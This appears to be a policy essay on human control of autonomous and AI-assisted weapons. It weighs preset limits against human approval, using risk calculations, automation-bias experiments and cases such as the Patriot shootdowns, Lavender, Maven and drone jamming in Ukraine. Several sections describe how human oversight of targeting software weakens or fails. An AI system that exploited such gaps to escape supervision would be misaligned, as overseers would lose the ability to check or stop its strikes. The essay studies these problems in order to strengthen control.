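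iPRAW's statement contains a comparison that shows how narrow the gun's advantage is. It imagines one system that intercepts incoming munitions and another that also strikes back at the place they came from. Neither needs a person to select or engage a target. For interception, iPRAW thinks that good design and continued supervision could provide meaningful control. Before a counterattack, somebody would have to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement, because the launcher may be standing next to a school. The ship's crew knows a great deal about the sea around it and perhaps nothing about that school.

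The gun's record is also weaker evidence for purely indirect control than it looks. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues found that people directly supervised all existing autonomous weapons, and that most loitering munitions were meant to be supervised too. Decades of acceptable use therefore show that limits can work when a crew is also watching, but not how the limits would perform alone. Armies may soon have more experience with loitering munitions. The Iran war that began in February 2026 was the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions and drones from the start, according to WiredGov's *Clear Warning* (2026).

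### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how a shorter mission can substitute for a supervisor, and vice versa. Suppose, as an illustration, that civilians come near a target at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. The chance that nobody comes within *t* hours is e^(−0.5t), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that at least one person comes is 1 − e^(−0.5t).

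This is about 12% for a fifteen-minute mission and about 63% for a two-hour one. Over the nine hours that a Harpy NG can fly, it would be 99%.

A supervisor who notices 80% of arrivals and calls off the mission on seeing anybody lowers this risk. The supervisor misses the first arrival in a fifth of the two-hour missions in which civilians arrive, or about 13% of all two-hour missions (20% of 63%). A two-hour mission with this supervisor is thus about as safe as a fifteen-minute mission with nobody watching. If the supervisor only pauses the attack until the civilians have left, each new arrival is another chance to miss somebody, and the figure rises to 18%.

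| Mission | Arrivals per hour | Supervisor | Chance of an unnoticed arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | None | 12% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | None | 63% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | Notices 80%, calls off the mission | 13% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | Notices 80%, only pauses it | 18% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | As in the third row, but the enemy jams the link in half of all missions | 38% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | None | 63% |

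This supports the view that indirect control can sometimes protect civilians as well as direct control does. An unnoticed arrival does not always lead to a death, since people may leave before the strike or stand far enough away. But the comparison depends heavily on the estimates used, as the last two rows show. If jamming cuts the radio link in half of all missions, the supervisor provides less protection and the average risk triples. If the planners counted passers-by on a quiet day and the attack takes place on market day, with four arrivals an hour, the fifteen-minute mission is as dangerous as the unsupervised two-hour one.

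Assuming that people arrive at random may be a worse error than using the wrong rate. People often arrive in groups, such as by bus, at the end of a shift or after prayers. An explosion may also bring neighbours running to help, so a strike on one target can sharply raise the risk near a second. An average from the previous week won't reflect that. The 80% figure is also doubtful if it comes from a short trial with alert staff, because people who watch a dependable machine for hours tend to stop checking it.

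A cap on the number of engagements reduces the risk of a different mistake, attacking the wrong object. Suppose a drone carries ten missiles and misidentifies its target in 2% of engagements. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike in ten is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A cap of one engagement lowers that chance to 2%.

The cap is most valuable when the 2% estimate is wrong. If every civilian radar in the area matches the profile, the errors are no longer independent, and the drone could strike ten of them in a row. Under the cap it can strike only one, however bad the software is. Few other indirect measures set a limit that doesn't depend on an estimate. The cap does assume that the counter works and that the commander doesn't launch ten drones with one engagement each. It also limits the number of strikes, not the number of victims, so the commander still has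 to choose a warhead that won't destroy neighboring buildings.

### Weapons that learn or swarm

Test results are useful only if the weapon tested is the same as the one used in combat. This can still be true of most machine-learning software, because engineers train it, freeze it and then test the frozen version. If they deploy that version, the 300 trials were at least done on the right software.

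If the software keeps learning after activation, the trials tested an earlier version of it. Boulanin and colleagues mention that people have called such weapons "unpredictable by design". The draft's rule against changing mission parameters addresses this only if states interpret it to cover the recognition software. A more ordinary problem is that engineers may want to update the software between missions every week, because the enemy keeps changing its signals. The December draft would have states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An army could then repeat hundreds of trials every week or fight with outdated software while it waits, but during a war it will be tempted to decide instead that the week's change was not significant.

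Swarms, groups of munitions that coordinate with one another, make the calculation harder in another way. Testing a single munition shows how it reacts to radars, but not how it reacts to the other munitions in a swarm. A swarm of twelve contains 66 pairs, and each pair can exchange information in many different situations. If one munition misidentifies a weather station as a military radar and passes the identification on, the errors are no longer independent, and a single mistake can lead to twelve strikes.

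Supervising the swarm closely would take more people than an army that buys swarms to save personnel is likely to provide. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed that running robots safely requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. By that formula, twelve munitions with one warhead each would need 25 people.

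A commander could instead cap the whole swarm at, say, three strikes. But the munitions would have to keep a shared count, and if the enemy jams the links between them, each munition's count may stay at zero after others have struck. It is safer to divide the permission before launch, so that three munitions may each strike once in their own part of the box and the other nine may only search. This limit works despite jamming, and testers can check it one munition at a time, but it gives up much of the flexibility that armies want from swarms.

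## Does a person who approves or supervises each strike control it?

People who want somebody to approve or watch every strike usually assume that this person will catch mistakes that limits and testing have missed. If so, direct control is the stronger kind. But a person can catch mistakes only under certain conditions. Suppose the munition on the coast has found a radar and is waiting for the operator's approval. For that approval to be a real check:

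- The operator needs time to look at the evidence before the munition runs short of fuel or the radar switches off.
- The operator needs information that could expose a mistake, such as a camera picture or a map of civilian radars. A line of text reading "hostile radar, 94%" is not enough.
- The operator has to understand the software well enough to know, for instance, that it confuses some weather radars with military ones.
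- The operator needs the authority to refuse without first proving the software wrong.
- The workload has to be manageable, because thirty munitions may ask for approval at once.

An operator who lacks even one of these might do no more than delay the strike. For example, unlimited time doesn't help an operator who sees only the label.

### Experiments on trusting the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten test rounds. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aeroplane, and had to say whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds an adviser then recommended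 an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether it was right.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, rose to 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

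But the advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to software than of how often they are wrong to do so.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. This time they looked separately at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. In these rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences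 such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

This is encouraging for direct control, although the experiment can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were more influenced by advisers with extensive testing, switching in 8.5% of rounds compared with 4.6% for advisers still in training. Kahn and colleagues regard this as sensible, and in real life it would be, but in the experiment these advisers were no more likely to be right. An army could likewise raise its officers' trust in a system just by telling them it had passed its tests, even if the tests were poor.

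The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These rates, which would be a serious drawback of human checks, are probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and needed no change.

All the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them less likely to be swayed by it. An officer reviewing a list of targets compiled by software sees the software's answer first and may have to review targets for hours, whereas the cadets' whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. The 8% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a tired reviewer in a war. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a danger that the software has failed to flag.

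Better software may make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer lets 8% of the wrong ones through, leaving four wrong strikes. Engineers then improve the software until only five targets are wrong, but the reviewer, who now almost never sees a mistake, becomes careless and lets 60% of them through (an invented figure), leaving three. The better software still does less harm overall, so carelessness alone doesn't prove that automation has made things worse. But the reviewer, who used to remove 46 wrong targets, now removes two and so barely affects the outcome, even if the army calls this review human control.

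Having a person supervise strikes with the power to veto them may be a weaker check than having a person approve each one. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If soldiers think about blame in the same way, some will find it easier to let a doubtful strike go ahead by not vetoing it than to approve it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

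During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. A Royal Air Force inquiry, which the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) summarised for Parliament, found that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery fired under its self-defence rules.

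The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed, though it seemed to the crew to be working normally. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the inquiry named the Patriot's target classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training as key factors.

In April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Involving more people did not prevent the mistake. If they were all relying on much the same radar data, their agreement added little evidence, because anything that misled one of them would probably have misled the others.

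The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

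The operators also had little information they could use to question an alarm. The identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone" because its links to other units were weak. To remedy this failure of human control, the Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

But the same batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles killed anyone. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Waiting for a person to deliberate about each target makes sense when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, but it could be disastrous if forty missiles arrive at once.

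People also misidentify targets when software plays little part. In a third incident that the Board examined, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. Training crews to trust their software less might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. Crews need a way to tell when the software is likely to be wrong, and that is hard to develop during an attack.

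### AI-generated targets in Gaza

The operators who authorised strikes on targets that Israel's Lavender software identified in Gaza formally had direct control, but some reports suggest they may have exercised little of it.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about the Lavender software. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

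The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Drawing on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the account of checks lasting seconds was "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

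The six officers' account remains an allegation, but if it is accurate, the reviewers lacked the time and information to control the strikes they approved. Even if Kahn and colleagues' version is right, a commander who decides that 80% confidence in somebody's identity is enough may do more to determine who dies than a reviewer does later. Because that limit is set in advance, the strikes would depend heavily on indirect control even though a person approved each one.

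### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within 38 days. The forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, whose account appears in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

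A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace alone doesn't show that people failed to check the targets, because reviewers can work in parallel and staff had studied some of these targets long before the war. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours, or about 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. The number of reviewers therefore matters a great deal, and armies buy such software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 in the Iraq war. Twenty people could not also do those 500 hours of reviewing in a day, because each would have to work for 25 hours.

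Steven Feldstein, a former US official, considers the time for review "exceedingly small". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as warning that "mistakes will be made". This is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Evidence that rushed reviews caused a particular strike would have to come from that strike's records.

The deadliest reported strike of the war shows why the distinction matters. On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to the American television station KEYT.

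A preliminary American inquiry found the United States at fault for the strike, the Oman Observer reported in *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. When AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July, the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, and the Pentagon still had not released them in late November. Sources told reporters the military had relied on outdated intelligence about a site it believed to be a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An official also said the failures went back years.

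It is much less clear whether AI contributed. Investigators examined the possibility, and O'Connor mentions press reports of over-reliance on AI. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who said human analysts had made the mistake. According to these sources, the analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. The public evidence does not justify counting Minab as an AI error.

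The strike is better evidence about human approval. According to Albergotti, military lawyers scrutinise the list from which the target probably came, and reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. They had little reason to doubt a file that listed the site as military. Giving them more time with the same file, or adding another person to approve it, would probably have changed nothing. They needed to see newer pictures next to the old ones, and somebody had to prepare that comparison beforehand. So direct control depends on much of the same early work as indirect control.

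*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a much smaller attack, in Syria in 2019, in which AI's role is clearer. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

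A person may approve every strike while software determines which targets come up for approval. Here, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided that it was a threat. But the commander faced this decision in the middle of a raid only because the software had drawn attention to the vehicle.

How much a person adds also depends on whether they are better at the task than the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Image recognition has probably improved since then. But with figures like these, it is well worth having an analyst examine the image, because only approving Maven's label would waste the analyst's greater accuracy.

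### Jamming and cables in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots on both sides fly small attack drones using live video from onboard cameras. When the enemy jams the radio link, the pilot may lose the picture just before impact. Developers on both sides have responded with software for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target, and the drone steers itself onto it even if the link fails.

This is still direct control in one sense, because a person has chosen and approved that target. But nobody can now stop the attack. If the software loses track of a truck and follows the ambulance behind it, the pilot may never know. Jamming also gives armies a reason to let drones find their own targets, although that is harder. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

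A rule that somebody must be able to stop every attack until impact would therefore ground many radio-controlled drones wherever the enemy jams. An army fighting for survival is unlikely to obey it. Some drones are immune to radio jamming because they trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, giving the pilot a clear picture all the way to the target. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. A munition searching for radars far behind the front could hardly use one. Jamming makes direct control harder in some missions and impossible in others.

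A fibre-optic drone comes close to ideal direct control. The pilot has a live picture, selects the target and can turn the drone away at the last moment. But a pilot can use the same control to hunt civilians. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with short-range drones in and around the city of Kherson, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. It reported that the attacks had killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds more. Russia denies targeting civilians.

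The Commission's conclusion depends on the operators having been able to see whom they were attacking, and it holds whether a drone flew by cable or by radio. The operators controlled the weapon well and used it to commit murder. More human control would not have protected the victims. Replacing human control with preset limits would not have protected them either, because commanders who want to kill civilians can choose target profiles that fit civilians.

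### Better direct control, or less of it?

A defender of direct control can fairly reply that most of these people were working under bad conditions, so armies should improve the conditions and keep the people. The Defense Science Board said much the same about the Patriot. How far the reply succeeds depends on the case:

| Evidence | Does it count against direct control itself? |
| --- | --- |
| Patriot shootdowns | Mostly not, since better displays, identification and training would have helped. It does in a heavy attack, when nobody has time to assess each missile. |
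| Automation bias | Partly. The cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, but people find it hard to stay alert when software is almost always right. |
| Brief checks reported in Gaza | No. If the reports are true, commanders chose to work that way. |
| The Minab school | It counts against relying on approval alone, since reviewers can't correct a file without newer information. |
| Jamming | Yes, where a cable or another secure link won't work. |
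| Drone attacks around Kherson | No. They show unlawful intent. |

The reply also counts against comparing badly run direct control with well-run indirect control. An army that gives its reviewers 20 seconds for each target would probably also be careless about the box and the target profile.

But better checks take time. If reviewers spend half an hour on each target, an army must employ more reviewers or strike fewer targets. Other states could reasonably demand this. The army would lose some of the speed it bought the software for, though, so it will be tempted to keep the person who approves and drop the conditions that make the approval useful, which a rule requiring only approval would allow.

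For that reason, a rule requiring direct control would need to cover the conditions, and armies would need to test them. Airport security scanners sometimes show staff a picture of a bag with a gun that isn't there, to check whether they are still paying attention. An army could similarly plant false targets in its reviewers' lists, with a safeguard to prevent anybody from attacking them, and count how many the reviewers approve late in a shift. It would also have to investigate real strikes afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor quotes, thinks the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides.

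## What makes control meaningful?

An officer who approves a strike after reading only "hostile radar, 94%" formally has direct control but hardly any real control. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what this officer lacks. In a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, Richard Moyes of Article 36 derived it from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that somebody who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signal, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Neither premise requires a person to act at the moment of the strike, so the phrase leaves room for indirect control. How much room depends on what makes control meaningful, and writers disagree about that.

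### Four accounts

Article 36 lists four elements of meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. The users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place. Somebody must make a timely judgement before activating the weapon, and it must be possible to intervene in time afterwards. A system of accountability must cover the people who build the weapon and supply the information, as well as the commander. Many people may gather the information, but it has to be brought together somewhere for an informed judgement to be possible.

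Indirect control can satisfy this account if the mission is short and the commander knows the place well. A longer mission weakens control, partly because the commander's aims may change in the meantime. The paper says that some ability to intervene "may be necessary" for longer missions, but it doesn't specify a threshold.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow from philosophical work on when people are responsible for what they do. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may stay indoors even when a person outside needs help. This behaviour comes from the person's own mind but doesn't respond to good reasons. By analogy, a weapon is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Under this condition, which they call "tracking",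 the weapon would have to behave differently if children were at the target.

A system can do well in trials and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without mistakes. It was detecting snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the time of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Indirect control can therefore meet both conditions. Engineers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings, such as by giving self-driving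 cars a separate lane so that they never meet a cyclist. An exclusion zone does the same for a weapon if people stay out of it.

Merel Ekelhof shifted attention from the weapon's operator to the armed force as a whole. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof argued that any analysis of human control should begin with how militaries actually choose and attack targets. Ekelhof also wrote in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that doesn't state the organisation's own view, that asking whether the pilot who bombs in bad weather has meaningful control "may be the wrong question". Some of the people who share control approve a target before anyone considers which weapon to use.

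Indirect control fits this account easily, because much of the control in modern air war is already indirect. But the account describes where control lies, not how much is enough. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof complained that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and distributed control doesn't settle what it means.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, proposed a threshold. A weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody has to be present at the strike, but doubt that the procedure guarantees control. The procedure can require a commander to consider the weapon's accuracy, its resistance to hacking and the training of its crew,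 but it can't ensure that a busy commander understands them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), leave the least room for indirect control. They argue that people must keep three jobs: catching mistakes that the machine's safeguards miss, remaining answerable in a criminal court, and making the moral decisions about life and death. By default, a person must therefore choose the target, either independently or from a list. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses:

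- Approving the software's choice might suffice if planners had already decided on the target, or in a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians.
- Supervision with a veto might suffice for purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as a ship's gun against missiles.
- Preset limits alone would not suffice, unless they were so tight that the choice of target was in effect a human one.

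They would accept a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divided the tanks among themselves, because a person had chosen that line. They are much warier of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search a designated area for targets. An early version could only work that way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets with a laser.

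### One hour over the coast

Suppose the commander on the coast shortens the munition's mission to an hour but keeps the other limits. A few families live near the radars. Either nobody can reach the munition after launch, or an operator watches a live picture and can abort the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a similar weapon, the Harpy NG, but the other verdicts in the table are inferences from each account's general conditions.

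| Account | Is control meaningful if nobody can reach the munition? | And if an operator watches and can abort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Perhaps, if the commander knows the radars and their surroundings well | Probably |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, unless the army can keep civilians away | Yes, if somebody understands the munition and accepts responsibility for it |
| Ekelhof | It depends on how well people planned the attack | It still depends on the planning, but one more person shares control |
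| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | No, a person must choose the radar unless states have agreed on an exception |

For Article 36, much depends on whether "a hostile radar in this box" is specific enough to count as one military objective. Its paper gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. Attacking each vehicle in turn may be reasonable if the group is in a limited area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread over unfamiliar ground, the commander's legal judgement eventually becomes inadequate, but Article 36 acknowledges that the law doesn't determine when. On the coast, three known radars belonging to one battery would make a better case than a suspected radar somewhere in 300 square kilometres.

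Tracking fails without the radio link because nothing in the arrangement would respond if the camper van arrived. With the link, the operator can respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that an unlawful attack can be under meaningful human control if the weapon does what its commander wants. Oddly, then, a commander who doesn't care about the van would have control over the unreachable munition, while one who does care would not control an identical munition. This makes sense if control is only a precondition for acting well, but it means a state could meet the tracking condition and still commit a crime.

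Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even an operator watching the munition isn't enough, because it is an offensive weapon and the operator's veto tends to become a formality, partly through automation bias. They also note that the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital during the mission. That is a good reason to distrust a munition that operators can't contact after launch, but a weaker reason to reject a supervised one, since an alert operator would see the school. They think states, not the army that wants to launch, should decide whether such supervision is good enough.

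Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and longtime critic of autonomous weapons, is more open to this kind of mission. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he writes that military systems are relatively easy to tell from non-military ones in missions to suppress air defences, and that a carefully drawn "kill box" might greatly reduce the risk of unlawful strikes. But the weapon would still have to detect civilians near the target, which the munition on the coast can't do.

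The accounts therefore disagree about whether a person must choose the particular radar and whether someone or something must be able to react during the hour. Two moral objections to indirect control are relevant to these disagreements.

### Who answers for the strike?

If engineers, testers, staff officers and a commander each control part of an attack, each may have an excuse when it goes wrong. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) gave the classic argument that nobody may be properly responsible. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, or been unable to predict what a learning system would do. The commander didn't control the aircraft's choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks that people who fight owe their enemies at least enough respect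 to ensure that someone can answer for their deaths, so it would be wrong to use a weapon that normally makes this impossible.

This argument concerns machines far more independent than the munition on the coast. Sparrow concedes that using a weapon that is merely unpredictable at times is like firing long-range artillery, where the commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His objection also counts against some forms of direct control, because human approval does not fully solve the problem he raises. A pilot may decide to fire because an AI display marks an aircraft as hostile, and it is then unclear how far the pilot is to blame if the display is wrong.

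Later versions don't depend on such an independent machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. After a strike on a hospital, the commander could claim that nobody could have foreseen the software's bizarre mistake, and the testers could claim that they couldn't test it for every battlefield. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that seems even more likely in practice. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The engineer's unread warning about weather radars would produce this situation.

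The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that blame is appropriate because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Wood's *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise concludes that in almost all cases someone is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* adds that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among its members, so armies don't need a new theory of responsibility for these weapons.

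This reply works morally for the munition on the coast, where the commander drew the box and signed the order, but it works less well in court, because "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in law. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, military commanders can be guilty of their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But the doctrine requires a crime that the commander failed to prevent, and Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, notes that a weapon without intent may not commit one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with cyber operations, concludes that the doctrine "deepens rather than resolves" the problem. It adds that the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do.

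Oddly, a commander who should have known that soldiers were about to kill civilians can go to prison, but one who should have known that a munition would kill them may escape prison if no soldier committed a crime. States could close this gap by making it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly. Meanwhile, the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation is no substitute for punishing individuals.

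In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. A general who did so would give the victims' families somebody to blame and might insist on better tests, but wouldn't gain any more control over the munition by accepting the blame.

Spreading control has a logical drawback. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that choose by judging the options on several criteria. Unless a single member determines the outcome, such a procedure leaves a gap in responsibility or what they call fragmentation. An army is in a better position than a committee because one officer usually signs the order. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) blames any accountability gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than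 on the technology. That seems right for a weapon as simple as the munition on the coast.

### Must a person decide on each killing?

Some critics would object to indirect control on grounds of dignity even if a court could always find somebody to convict. Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". Amoroso and Tamburrini quote Sparrow's argument that even in war people must acknowledge their enemies as persons, and that when software selects the target there is "no one who decides" whether that person lives or dies. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners lead with the dignity argument, because better sensors could resolve concerns about misidentification but not about dignity.

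One reply is that soldiers have long killed without such decisions. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps months after the person who laid it has left. If these deaths don't violate human dignity, it is hard to see why a death caused by a loitering munition would.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines too, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. Since most states have banned those mines, they make a poor precedent for new weapons. Artillery is harder to dismiss as a precedent. A defender of the dignity argument can say that somebody chose to shell a particular trench because of the soldiers in it, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon chooses only a description and leaves the software to find people who match it. The difference is real, but it is small when gunners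 shell a whole area without knowing who is there.

Scholars also dispute whether weapons make decisions at all. Legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics misuse the term "decision", according to *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to his work. The reply argues that these weapons still deserve scrutiny because they change the role of the people who decide. In the coastal mission, for example, the commander used to choose a particular radar and now chooses a type of radar.

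The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises a practical difficulty. Armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote operation, so outsiders often won't know whether a person or a machine chose a victim, and could say only that the attack might have violated somebody's dignity. This would make a rule hard to enforce, but it doesn't show that the victim suffered no wrong. A judge who secretly decides a case by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if the verdict looks like any other.

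*Robots and respect* argues that killing fewer civilians than the average soldier wouldn't be enough to justify autonomous weapons, because soldiers can't excuse the deliberate or negligent killing of two civilians by pointing out that others usually kill three. But the people whose lives the better weapons would save also have dignity, and they might reasonably object to dying for a principle about who makes the decision.

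The dignity argument is most persuasive against weapons that target people, so it supports a ban like the one the ICRC wants. It gives almost no reason to oppose a gun that shoots at missiles. A radar with a crew falls in between, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat crewed targets much like people. Human approval doesn't necessarily resolve the dignity concern. If an officer in Gaza checked only that a target was a man, the officer decided to kill him without considering him as a person.

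### Is the term too vague?

Russia and the United States have called terms such as "meaningful human control" subjective, and the United States has also called them vague. Article 36 replied to this kind of criticism in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and that "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the control they want. The reply is fair, particularly to the United States, whose own directive requires "appropriate" levels of judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini see an advantage in the phrase's "constructive ambiguity", which may help governments with different views to negotiate. But states will eventually have to define the term, because commanders cannot apply an ambiguous requirement.

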